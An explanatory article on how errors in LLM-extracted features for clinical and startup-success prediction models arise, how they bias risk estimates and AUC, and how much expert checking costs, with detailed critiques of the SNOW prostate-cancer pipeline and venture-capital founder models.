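# Human verification of LLM-generated features in high-stakes prediction: cost, scalability and error control

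## How a language model's output becomes an input to a risk prediction

A risk prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a person or a case into a probability, such as the probability that a cancer will return within five years or that a young company will succeed. Statisticians call these facts features, or predictors. Some, such as age or a blood test result, can be taken directly from a database. Others are in free text, such as a doctor's notes or a founder's profile. Traditionally, a person reads these records and enters the values by hand, a process called manual abstraction.

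Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that reading. An LLM-generated feature is a prediction model's input that an LLM defined, or whose value an LLM extracted or judged from text. The main appeal of using LLMs is speed. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, an LLM filled in forms from radiation oncology notes in an average of 16 seconds per note, and its entries matched the hospital's routine data about 84% of the time. Some of the mismatches came from errors in the routine data, which served as the reference standard (the values researchers treat as correct when they measure accuracy). About 7.5% of the routine values disagreed with a manual review. Wrong inputs can distort a prediction, so when the stakes are high, someone has to decide which of the LLM's entries an expert should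 check.

### One feature from note to risk estimate

After a child suffers a blow to the head, doctors must decide whether to order a CT scan, which can reveal a brain injury but exposes the child to radiation. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a model for this decision from five yes/no questions. The question with the most weight is whether the notes mention that the patient lost consciousness.

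A statistical program first picked out phrases in the notes that were associated with the diagnosis, and the LLM turned them into candidate questions, which were the feature definitions. The LLM then read each child's notes and answered the questions. Its answers were the feature values, which software converted to 1s and 0s.

This cleaning step can go badly. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 LLMs yes/no questions about 29 medical conditions. Some models did not end with "yes" or "no" as instructed, so another LLM had to sort their prose into answers. About 4% of answers were missing overall, but for one model 65% were missing, so its score depended almost entirely on whether the researchers excluded the missing answers or counted them as mistakes.

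The last step is to weight each answer. Feng and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, which gave unconsciousness a weight of 1.58. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of brain injury by *e* to the power 1.58, or about 4.9, if the other answers stay the same. If a child's risk would be 5% with a "no", a "yes" raises it to about 20%, so one misread sentence can move the estimate by about 15 percentage points.

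Researchers usually judge the finished model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A model with an AUC of 0.8 assigns a child with a brain injury a higher risk than a child without one eight times in ten. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) tried an early form of this design in which a radiologist wrote the questions for chest X-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", yielding 105 features. Flan-T5, an LLM small enough to run on a single graphics card, answered the questions, and a linear model weighted the answers. Each answer was recorded as the probability that the LLM gave to "yes". Replacing these probabilities with yes-or-no answers lowered the AUC by between 0.02 and 0.09 across four tasks, a sign that the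 LLM's uncertainty carried useful information. On hospital records, billing codes stood in for manually abstracted features, and models built on the LLM's answers predicted readmission and death in hospital about as well as models built on the codes. Billing codes are noisy, though, so this result is weaker evidence than a match with careful chart review would be.

### Where errors enter and what a person could check

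A definition can be so vague that two readers answer it differently. In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, clinicians working with Feng and colleagues objected to such questions. Examples were then added to "high-risk surgery", such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss above 500 mL. A definition can also restate the outcome being predicted. McInerney and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting death that uses the question "Is the patient at risk of death?" The answer would probably predict well, but nobody can verify it against the record because it is itself a forecast, whereas a reader can look up whether the patient has an enlarged heart. Checking definitions takes little work because the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of patients.

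An LLM can answer even a sound question wrongly, and recall and precision measure how often it does. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the LLM flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. If 100 patients have diabetes and the LLM flags 90 of them along with 60 healthy people, recall is 90% and precision is 60%. The two can differ widely. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, found that a small open model had a recall of 0.97 against chart review but a precision of only 0.4, so most of its "yes" answers were false. In the test by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4o had a lower recall (64%) than precision (79%). The newest commercial model in that test dates from October 2024, so current systems may well do better. The large differences between conditions are probably the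 more durable finding, and they make an average score a poor guide to the accuracy of any one feature.

Checking a value is slow because a person has to open the record. An LLM can shorten the search by attaching a rationale, which gives its reasons for the answer and often quotes the note. Mukherjee and colleagues used software to confirm that the quoted words appeared in the note, but a person still has to judge whether they support the answer. The stated reasons also may not be what produced the answer.

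Some features also need arithmetic. Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, describe prostate biopsy reports that give the length of the cancer in one passage and the length of the tissue core in another, in either centimetres or millimetres. The useful feature is the percentage of the core's length that is cancerous, which a person or program must calculate.

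An LLM can extract a patient's risk factors correctly and still assign the wrong risk category. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 30 invented patient descriptions. The models extracted the traditional heart risk factors almost perfectly, but their final risk categories agreed only moderately with those of a panel of cardiologists. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used a spreadsheet to apply the published formula to the values the models had extracted. For the 20 patients to whom the formula applied, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. The original test was harsh because the prompt left out the formula, so the models had to recall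 it. Still, ordinary software can fix this problem, so experts' time is better spent on other work.

A feature can also contain information that would not be available at the moment of prediction. This leakage inflates measured performance. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone and reached an AUC of about 0.97. Hospitals finalise those codes after discharge, and "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care" were among the strongest predictors. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 used such codes.

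Leakage is harder to notice in free text. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, point out that clinicians write about what they expect to happen, so a note with a valid timestamp can still reveal a decision that nobody has formally made yet. A reviewer can ask when anyone could first have known each feature, as the clinicians in the head injury project did when "brain bleed" appeared among the predictors. Ramadan and colleagues advise using the time the record system stored an entry, because other timestamps are often unreliable.

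Checking only the final prediction is quicker, but it can hide a faulty input. McInerney and colleagues show a case in which a feature pushed the model the wrong way but the prediction was still right. They also describe an apparent false alarm for fluid in the lungs, where a radiologist read the report and found that the model was correct and the reference label was wrong.

### What wrong values do to the estimated risk

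Random errors have no pattern, like the small differences between readings when someone steps on the same scale twice. Systematic errors recur in the same kind of case or depend on the outcome. In the heart risk study, 10 of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, and averaging over more patients does not cancel this kind of error.

Even errors without any such lean do damage. Suppose that a feature is truly present in 10% of patients. An LLM extracts it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which means that it correctly answers "no" for 95% of the patients who lack the feature. Among 1,000 patients the counts are these:

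| | Truly present | Truly absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM records "yes" | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| LLM records "no" | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The LLM is right about 945 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 94.5%, but 45 of the 135 positives it records, a third, are false. Patients without the feature outnumber those with it nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false positives.

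Suppose the true risk of the outcome is 30% with the feature and 5% without it. The 135 recorded positives include 90 people at 30% risk and 45 at 5%, so their average risk is about 21.7%. The recorded negatives include ten high-risk patients whom the LLM missed, which raises their average risk to about 5.3%. The difference in risk between the two recorded groups is therefore about 16 percentage points, compared with a true difference of 25. The AUC of the feature on its own falls only from 0.66 to 0.64, so a team that tracked only the AUC would hardly notice the change.

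This calculation assumes that the LLM's errors do not depend on the outcome. Among patients who have the feature, the LLM must miss it equally often in those who later suffer the outcome and those who do not. Among patients without the feature, it must report the feature equally often in both groups. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, states this condition formally for survival models, which predict the time until an event.

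Where it holds, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by 0.655, which is the share of recorded positives that are truly positive (0.667) minus the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive (0.012). Sondhi generalises that factor to many features at once and uses it to approximately correct a model's weights from summary figures that a data vendor could publish. Precision and recall alone are not enough, because two extraction systems can match on both and still bias a model differently. This can happen when errors in one feature depend on the true value of another, as when a system overstates age mainly in treated patients. The correction does not change individual records, so the 45 patients with a false "yes" still have one.

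Leakage breaks the assumption in the opposite direction. If the LLM reads notes that hint at how each case ended, every count in the table could stay the same while 22 of the 45 false positives fall on patients who went on to have the outcome, compared with about two under the original assumption. The risk would then be 36% among recorded positives and 3% among recorded negatives. That 33-point gap is wider than the true gap of 25 points, and the AUC would rise to 0.78, but accuracy, precision and recall would not change. The advantage would disappear in live use, where the hints do not exist yet.

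Errors that follow a pattern can mislead even without leakage. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that random noise weakens an association, while errors tied to other characteristics of the data can bias it in either direction and even reverse its sign.

### When the values come from a different reader later

A team may develop its model on carefully abstracted records and then run it on whatever the hospital's software supplies. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated such a switch using numerical predictors with known amounts of error. When a model's single predictor was noisier in use than in development, the average AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655. The predicted risks also became far too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.38. A slope of 1 would mean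 that the predictions were spread as widely as they should be.

When the values instead had less measurement error in use than in development, the AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the calibration slope was about 3.1, meaning that predictions were too close to the average. A constant shift in the measurements did not change the AUC but caused the model to overstate everyone's risk. Performance carried over only when the error was the same in both settings.

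The same happens in the yes/no example. A model trained on error-free abstraction assigns a 30% risk to every patient marked "yes". If it is given the LLM's values instead, only 21.7% of the patients marked "yes" will have the outcome. Having experts correct values only during development can therefore worsen a model's calibration in use. Luijken and colleagues recommend developing a model on measurements like those it will receive in practice, even when better ones are available.

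Replacing the LLM raises the same problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing a pattern of errors. An upgrade can therefore disrupt the predictions even if the new model is more accurate overall.

### Expert time against cases and tolerated error

The time needed to check every value grows with the number of patients times the number of features. At one minute per value, checking ten features for 10,000 patients takes about 1,670 hours. The time needed to review definitions barely depends on the number of patients. The teams that worked with Feng and colleagues spent one to two hours per round, over three or four rounds. In the prostate cancer study by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, oncologists and data scientists met about every other week for more than a year, partly to learn what the notes contained, and the final group had 147 patients.

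An expert could also check only some of the records. An expert who makes no mistakes and rereads only the 135 recorded positives in the table would remove all 45 false alarms. The gap in risk would recover from 16 points to almost 25, with less than a seventh of the reading that a full check requires. Rereading a random sample of 135 patients' records would catch only about six of the false alarms, but it would give an estimate of the error rates among the recorded negatives, which rereading the positives cannot.

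Neither check finds many of the ten patients whom the LLM missed. Each missed patient still appears to have a risk of about 5% when the true figure is 30%. That error may be tolerable in a research estimate averaged over thousands of people, but it may not be in a decision about whether to scan a child's head. Finding those ten patients requires reading some of the 865 records marked "no".

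## Prostate cancer recurrence: expert chart review against an automated pipeline

Wang and colleagues at Stanford compared two ways of extracting features from the records of 147 patients with prostate cancer to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. Experts first read every record themselves, the most thorough alternative to trusting an LLM. The team then built an automated pipeline for the same job, SNOW (Scalable Note-to-Outcome Workflow), which consists of several LLM agents, each with its own task and instructions.

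### Reading the biopsy reports by hand

In a prostate biopsy, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue from different regions of the gland, up to 14 in this study. A pathologist then describes each core and, if it contains cancer, grades the two most common growth patterns from 1 to 5, where higher means more aggressive. The pathologist adds the two grades to get a Gleason score, such as 4 + 4 = 8.

Over their year of meetings, the oncologists and data scientists chose which details to record with help from pathologists. For each core, they entered the grade, the percentage of the core that was cancerous and the percentage of the cancer that showed patterns 4 and 5.

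The reports did not always give these numbers. When a report gave only lengths, the reader had to calculate the percentage of the core. For the share of patterns 4 and 5, the team had to agree on a clinical proxy and derive the value from the Gleason scores.

Skipping such a calculation can affect the prediction, because the model needs a value for every patient and the team filled gaps with the average of the other patients. One report describes a core with a Gleason score of 8 and 1.0 cm of cancer but gives no percentage. If the reader leaves the percentage blank, a patient with aggressive disease enters the model with an average amount of cancer in that core.

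### One feature's path through SNOW

SNOW divides the work into five steps:

1. A discovery agent reads notes and proposes features, each with a definition and instructions for finding the value.
2. An extraction agent applies the instructions to every patient's notes.
3. A validation agent compares a sample of the values with the notes. It can accept the feature, remove it, rewrite the instructions and order a new extraction, or send the values for post-processing.
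4. A post-processing agent cleans up values that need it.
5. An aggregation agent writes code that combines values, for example to find the highest Gleason score in any region.

On their project page, *SNOW* (2025), Wang and colleagues trace one feature through this process. The feature is the percentage of cancer in the core from one region near the tip of the prostate. The first instructions covered only percentages stated in the report, so the extraction agent left blanks where the report gave a length. The validation agent flagged two of these blanks and added an instruction to divide the length of the cancer by the length of the core.

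The second extraction filled the blanks but introduced a new error. One patient had 2 mm of cancer in a core 0.8 cm long, which is 25%, but the extraction agent recorded 250%. The validation agent flagged the value and attributed it to a misplaced decimal point. It then instructed the extraction agent to double-check calculations and cap percentages at 100. After a third extraction, the validation agent accepted the feature, with values missing for three patients (about 2%).

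The validation agent's diagnosis was probably wrong. Dividing 2 by 0.8 gives 2.5, or 250%, so the extraction agent had most likely divided millimetres by centimetres. The new instructions do not mention units. If the same error happens again, the cap will turn 250% into 100%, which is a possible value but four times the correct 25%.

Dividing millimetres by centimetres makes every percentage ten times too large, but the result exceeds 100% only when the true figure is above 10%. A core that is 5% cancerous would come out as 50%, which a check for impossible values would not catch. The opposite mistake, dividing centimetres by millimetres, would turn 25% into 2.5%.

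Wang and colleagues state that all the values were correct after the third extraction. But the four examples they show from the final check don't include any percentages calculated from lengths, or the patient with the 250% error. Newer models probably make fewer such errors. As with the heart risk categories, ordinary software could also do the arithmetic from the lengths and units the LLM extracts.

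### When the checker is also an LLM

Sampling limits what any checker can find. Suppose an error affects four of the 147 patients and the checker sees a random sample of 20. About 55% of the time, the sample will include none of the four, and even a perfect checker would miss the error.

SNOW's checker is also an LLM, so it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the extraction agent, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, but reliability varied substantially with the task, the scoring instructions and the model. The reviewers concluded that LLM judges should complement experts, not replace them. Only six of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) dealt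 with extracting information from text, which is SNOW's task.

LLM agents that check one another can perform well, but confirming this requires a comparison with experts. Tian, Fard and colleagues (2026) had five agents debate whether clinical notes from 200 patients showed signs of cognitive decline. Fierce Healthcare reported that the agents achieved over 90% of expert-level accuracy without human guidance.

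Other designs use statistical or software checks. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), an LLM proposes rules for a risk score, and fixed statistical criteria decide which rules to keep. These criteria protect against rules that don't predict anything, but they would not reliably catch a misread note, since a feature can contain many wrong values and still predict the outcome. In *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026), an LLM writes code that calculates features from intensive care measurements, and software confirms that the code runs. The researchers still recommend expert review before clinical use, because code that runs without errors can contain invented medical logic.

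SNOW's feature definitions would also have benefited from expert review, as those in the head injury project did. The first version of the study lists 74 features to extract from the text, most of them repeated for each of the 14 regions, and seven to calculate from those. One feature records intraductal carcinoma, a form of cancer associated with worse outcomes. It is set to 1 if the phrase "intraductal carcinoma" appears in the description of any region, which, followed literally, would count a report that rules the condition out. Another feature is supposed to give the total number of cores but counts regions instead, so two cores from the same region would count as one. An LLM might interpret the first instruction sensibly anyway, but an expert could fix both definitions in a few minutes.

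### What 11 recurrences can show

Wang and colleagues published the first version of the study in August 2025. Their baseline model used only structured data: demographics, a score for other illnesses, and the highest pre-treatment level of PSA, a blood protein that often rises with prostate cancer. They then added features from the notes in three ways.

| Inputs to the prediction model | AUC, with spread across data splits |
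|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.691 ± 0.079 |
| Structured data and LLM answers to expert-written prompts | 0.732 ± 0.051 |
| Structured data and SNOW features | 0.761 ± 0.046 |
| Structured data and manual features | 0.771 ± 0.036 |

The team also tried 14 methods that turn text into numbers without defining any features. Six counted words and short phrases, and the other eight used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. None of the 14 improved on the structured data alone, even though the team had trained one of the embedding models on 16,872 pathology reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers made the prediction model too hard to fit with so few patients.

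The ± figures in the table show how much the AUC varied across 50 random divisions of the patients into three groups, and shouldn't be read as margins of error. For each division, the team trained the model on two groups and tested it on the third, rotating them so that each group served as the test set once. They repeated this with different divisions partly because formal tests for comparing AUCs are unreliable in small samples.

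But only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, and all 50 repetitions used the same 11. More repetitions would give a steadier average for these patients but would not show how the result would change with different patients. In *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a systematic review of models for heart valve patients, the reviewers declined to treat this kind of variation as a confidence interval.

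Hanley and McNeil (1982) provide a way to estimate the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of patients. For an AUC of *A*, with *n*₁ patients who had the outcome and *n*₀ who did not, the standard error (SE) is given by:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both rank above a random patient without it, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome ranks above two without it. The usual approximations are *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

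With *A* = 0.77, *n*₁ = 11 and *n*₀ = 136, *Q*₁ is 0.626 and *Q*₂ is 0.670. The standard error is then about 0.085, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.60 to 0.94. The standard error depends most on the size of the smaller group. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used the same formula with an expected 41 patients in the smaller group and 152 in the larger, and obtained a standard error of 0.047.

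The figure of 0.085 is approximate. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) notes that the formula assumes a particular distribution of scores and has no theoretical guarantee for others. In practice it often works well. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the actual scores, on 40 datasets from drug research, and the two agreed closely. They differed most in the datasets with only eight and 16 positive cases, which is the range of the Stanford study.

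Counting pairs of patients leads to the same conclusion without assumptions about distributions. Pairing each of the 11 patients who had a recurrence with each of the 136 who did not gives 1,496 pairs for the model to rank. The AUC difference of 0.010 between manual features and SNOW amounts to about 15 of these pairs. If one patient with a recurrence dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by 0.09.

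Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise than these figures suggest, because an unusual group of patients tends to affect both methods in the same way. Hanley and McNeil's *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (2026) gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

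The comparison is inconclusive even under a generous assumption about that overlap. If the two AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.038, and the 95% confidence interval would run from SNOW being 0.085 worse than the manual features to 0.065 better. The manual features improved on the structured data by only 0.080, so SNOW could lose all of that benefit or outperform the manual features by almost as much. On the same assumption, SNOW's own gain of 0.070 over the structured data is not clearly different from zero.

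Wang and colleagues describe SNOW as matching expert performance. Their results are compatible with that claim but cannot establish it. Estimating the difference to within 0.02 in either direction would take about 150 recurrences among some 2,000 patients, again assuming a correlation of 0.9.

### Five hours of oversight

In a revised version of the study, SNOW had an AUC of 0.767 and the manual features had an AUC of 0.762. This reversed the order of the two methods on the same 147 patients, which is not surprising when the difference is so small.

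The revision also tested SNOW on 2,084 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. They had a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. SNOW's features predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.851 and within a year with an AUC of 0.763, better than the structured data or the embedding and word-count methods. The team did not tune the pipeline for this task, so the result is good evidence that SNOW can find useful features outside prostate cancer. The result is also more precise than the one for prostate cancer, since the standard error of the 30-day AUC would be about 0.02 if about 6% of the patients died within 30 days.

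No experts abstracted these records by hand, though, so the test cannot show whether SNOW extracts information from them as well as an expert would. Leakage is also possible, because many of the notes in MIMIC-IV are discharge summaries, which may mention a transfer to hospice care that nobody would have known about at admission.

Wang and colleagues also changed their account of human involvement in the revision. In the first version, they described SNOW as working "without human intervention". They now report that it took 12 hours to produce the full table of features for the prostate cancer patients, with five hours of clinician oversight. They say this cut expert effort about 48-fold, which implies that the manual process took about 240 hours, or 1.6 hours per patient.

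That estimate is plausible. Cao, Lloyd and colleagues (2026) studied heart problems in cancer patients in *Cross-Institutional Validation of a novel LLM-Based Cardiac Event Extraction framework*. They put manual review at two hours per patient, or 822 hours in total, while their LLM took less than a minute per patient. Reviewing the 2,084 heart failure patients by hand at 1.6 hours each would take about 3,400 hours.

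The 48-fold figure excludes the work of building and setting up SNOW. The pipeline was modelled on the manual process, so its design benefited from the year that experts spent on the same reports. The heart failure test suggests that a hospital adopting the finished system would not have to repeat that year, but the figure does not show how much work it would have taken to develop SNOW without the manual process.

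Error control depends on what the clinicians did in those five hours, which Wang and colleagues do not specify in their summary of the revision. The first version had 74 extracted features for each of 147 patients, or 10,878 values. The clinicians cannot have checked every value against the notes, because they would have had less than two seconds for each. They would have had about four minutes for each of the 81 definitions, which is enough for a careful review.

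The answer also determines whether the five hours would grow with the number of patients, as they would if the clinicians spent them on individual records.

### Why a similar AUC does not mean the values are correct

Even a much larger study with identical AUCs would not show whether SNOW recorded the right values, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose SNOW misreads everything about one patient who had no recurrence, and the model moves that patient from the lowest estimated risk to the highest. The AUC over the whole group falls by only 1/136, or about 0.007. This has a negligible effect on the study, but the patient could receive unnecessary treatment.

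Overlapping features can also hide errors. Suppose three of a patient's cores are 10%, 25% and 40% cancerous. If SNOW leaves out the 10%, the highest percentage is still 40, and a model that relies mainly on the highest percentage will give almost the same prediction. If SNOW records the 25% as 100%, the highest percentage more than doubles. Both errors would lower average accuracy by the same amount, because each affects one core.

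SNOW and the experts also recorded different features. The experts recorded the share of cancer in patterns 4 and 5, which is missing from SNOW's list in the first version. SNOW recorded details such as prostate volume and whether cancer was present on both sides. Different sets of features can predict equally well, so SNOW could have made more reading errors than the experts and compensated with useful extra features, or it could have read the reports perfectly and chosen slightly less useful features.

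The results for the expert-written prompts are more informative on this point because the LLM looked for the same features that the experts had recorded, so the main difference was who read the notes. The LLM-extracted features gave an AUC of 0.732, compared with 0.771 for the manual features. Reading errors may account for that gap, but with 11 recurrences it could easily be chance.

A direct test would compare the values themselves, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison in the results of the first version or in the summary of the revision. Other teams have measured the accuracy of the values separately from the prediction. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI agents in heart medicine, describes ClinNoteAgents, a multi-agent system that extracts risk factors for readmission from the notes of 2,065 heart failure patients. Its conditional accuracy exceeded 90% for several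 vital signs, but that figure may leave out values the system failed to find.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) is a dataset that an automated pipeline extracted from hospital discharge summaries. Three doctors compared the extracted items with the source text in 171 cases. Two doctors independently checked 50 of these cases to measure how often they agreed. The team froze the pipeline before the review and did not correct the errors the doctors found, so the results describe the dataset as users receive it.

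A similar check on SNOW would be feasible. If about 95% of its values are correct, a random sample of 456 values would estimate its accuracy to within two percentage points. At one minute per value, the check would take less than eight hours. The sample would have to be larger if errors cluster in the same patients, and much larger to estimate accuracy reliably for each feature.

Experts have already recorded the percentage of cancer in each core for all 147 patients. The Stanford team could use software to compare these values with SNOW's, and an expert would then need to reread only the reports on which the two disagree.

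## Startup success: founder features used without reported human checks

The Stanford team could compare SNOW's values with those recorded by experts. Researchers in venture capital, where investors buy shares in young companies and expect most to fail, have built similar models without expert-recorded values. Kumar, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction*, used LLM-generated features to predict which of 10,825 founders would succeed. A founder counted as successful if their company went public at a valuation above $500 million, sold for more than that, or raised more than that from investors. Of the founders, 922 (8.5%) met this standard. The other founders' companies had raised between $100,000 and $4 million.

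Some of the features are facts, such as a founder's highest degree, and others are judgements. "Skill relevance" rates how well a founder's skills fit the startup's field on a scale from 0 to 4, and "domain expertise" rates how well their education and industry experience fit it on a scale from 0 to 3. Kumar and colleagues describe all 63 features as LLM-derived, but 38 remained when they removed the LLM features for a test, so probably about 25 came from the LLM.

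The features go into two models that each combine many decision trees. A linear regression merges the models' outputs with embeddings of the startup's description to estimate how much money the startup will raise in total. A logistic regression converts that estimate into a probability of success, and the system predicts success if the probability is 0.8 or above.

On test data, precision was about ten times the base rate, which is the share of founders who succeed, and recall was 36%. Such multiples are hard to compare because their maximum depends on the base rate. In the test group where 7.9% of founders succeeded, even a perfect model would score only 12.7. Converted into percentages and approximate counts, the results for that group of 722 founders look like this:

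| | With LLM features | Without LLM features |
|---|---|---|
| Precision as a multiple of the base rate | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| Precision | 82% | 36% |
| Recall | 36% | 26% |
| Successful founders found, out of 57 | about 21 | about 15 |
| Unsuccessful founders flagged | about 5 | about 26 |

An investor who followed the first model would mostly back startups that succeed, while one who followed the second would mostly back startups that don't. The LLM features therefore matter a great deal, yet Kumar and colleagues report no human check of their values. They acknowledge that the LLM may misclassify founders, particularly on subjective features such as skill relevance, and call for methods to detect and reduce hallucinations.

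Six of the seven authors work at Vela Research, the research arm of Vela Partners, which FinSMEs describes as an AI-powered venture capital firm in San Francisco. The firm has a commercial interest in showing that these methods work, and its staff also co-wrote several other studies discussed below, including the main public benchmark.

### What a funding error below 4% implies

Kumar and colleagues report that their estimates of total funding were off by an average of 3% to 4%. Such a small error is hard to believe for a forecast made when a company starts, because total funding depends on what happens over the following years, including market conditions and competitors' actions.

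The figure also fits poorly with the recall. Every unsuccessful company raised $4 million or less, and most successful ones presumably raised far more. An estimate accurate to within a few per cent would therefore separate successful from unsuccessful companies almost perfectly, but the model missed about 36 of the 57 successful founders in the group above. If each of those 36 companies had raised $500 million and the model had estimated $10 million, each error would be 98%, and these errors alone would bring the average across all 722 founders to 4.9%, higher than the 3.3% reported for the group. The conflict would be smaller if many of the 36 companies had sold for a high price after raising little.

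The team may have measured the error on the logarithm of funding, as is common for amounts that vary this much, though the paper does not mention it. A 4% error in the logarithm of $4 million means being wrong by a factor of about 1.8, which is more believable. Another possible explanation is that the features contained information from after the company's founding.

### How a later success can raise an earlier score

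Kumar and colleagues do not state a cut-off date for the information in their profiles. They say their feature engineering follows *Automating Venture Capital* (Ozince and Ihlamur, 2024), which includes its prompts. In that earlier study, GPT-4o received a founder's LinkedIn profile and the name of the founder's latest company, and wrote a summary. Ozince and Ihlamur instructed it to leave out jobs that began after the founding. They also instructed it to search the web for the value of the founder's previous companies, and a search run today can return pages written long after the date of the supposed prediction.

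GPT-4o then used the summaries to sort 300 founders, half of them successful, into ten levels. Level 8 was for founders known for "groundbreaking innovation" who had disrupted or created markets, and 11 of the 12 founders placed there were successful. All 25 founders at level 9, who had supposedly led a billion-dollar startup before their current one, were successful. A reviewer could use dates to check the level 9 placements. Level 8 is harder to check because people often earn a reputation for innovation through the success that the model is supposed to predict. Ozince and Ihlamur reviewed some early outputs by hand but not all 300. They warn that the LLM may have overstated founders' experience by counting overlapping jobs twice.

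The outcome can also leak into an LLM's scores without a search. If the training data covered a company's rise, the model may identify the founder and give a higher score for skill relevance, even if everything in the profile predates the success. Unlike the "brain bleed" feature that clinicians caught in the head injury project, this leakage isn't visible in the feature definition or the source text.

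*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates lookahead bias into how much of a company's outcome the model has memorised and how much it uses that memory when forecasting. The forecast is contaminated only if both are above zero. The study's measure of memorisation fell sharply for periods after the model's training data ended, as expected if it reflects memory rather than forecasting skill.

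### Hiding the founder's identity

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 9,000 founder profiles, edited to make the founders harder to recognise. Successful founders make up 9% of the profiles, which use only information from before each company's founding. The team removed dates and the names of people, companies and places. They replaced each university with its position in a world ranking and each job's dates with a range of years. They also merged 314 industry labels into 61 and dropped founders whom a model had identified at least twice.

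As a test of the anonymisation, two LLMs were asked to name 300 of the successful founders from their profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, identified 77% from the original profiles and 15% from the anonymised ones. DeepSeek-R1, without web access, identified 17% from the originals and 1.3% from the anonymised versions.

Anonymisation also made the LLMs worse at predicting success. GPT-4o had a precision of 45.8% when the team hid only the founder's name, and 29.1% on the fully anonymised profiles. For OpenAI's o3, precision fell from 51.7% to 42.4% and recall from 20.6% to 7.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the difference came from recognising founders. Some of it may have come from legitimate evidence, since an investor can learn something useful from the name of a former employer.

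This protection may not last. Lermen and Carlini (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an LLM agent with internet access could identify pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025, and current models would probably identify more of the founders. Half of the profiles are private, which keeps them out of future training data but does not make them harder to identify.

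### Cheaper ways to produce the features

Experts can contribute to the questions instead of checking the answers. In *Random Rule Forest (RRF)*, Griffin, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap LLM, write 100 yes/no questions about founders and then answer each one for every founder. The team discarded questions that did worse than chance, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by precision. The final model predicted success when the answer to at least 36 of the best 43 questions was "yes".

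This gave a precision of 50% on 500 test founders, 50 of whom were successful. Precision rose to 54% when the team added 20 questions based on traits that venture capital specialists had suggested, but that gain could easily be chance. During tuning, the team required the model to flag between 30 and 50 founders. If it flagged about 40 in the test, four percentage points is only one or two founders, and the margin of error on each result is about 15 points.

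The test set's 10% success rate also inflates the model's precision. Griffin and colleagues estimate the real rate for early-stage startups at about 2%. At that rate, a precision of 50% would drop to about 16% if recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same.

The specialists suggested traits but did not check the answers, and the paper does not describe a review of the questions for leakage. One of the ten highest-ranked questions was "Has the founder successfully raised funding for their startup from reputable investors?" If "their startup" includes the current company, the answer could reveal part of the outcome, a problem an expert could spot by reading the list once.

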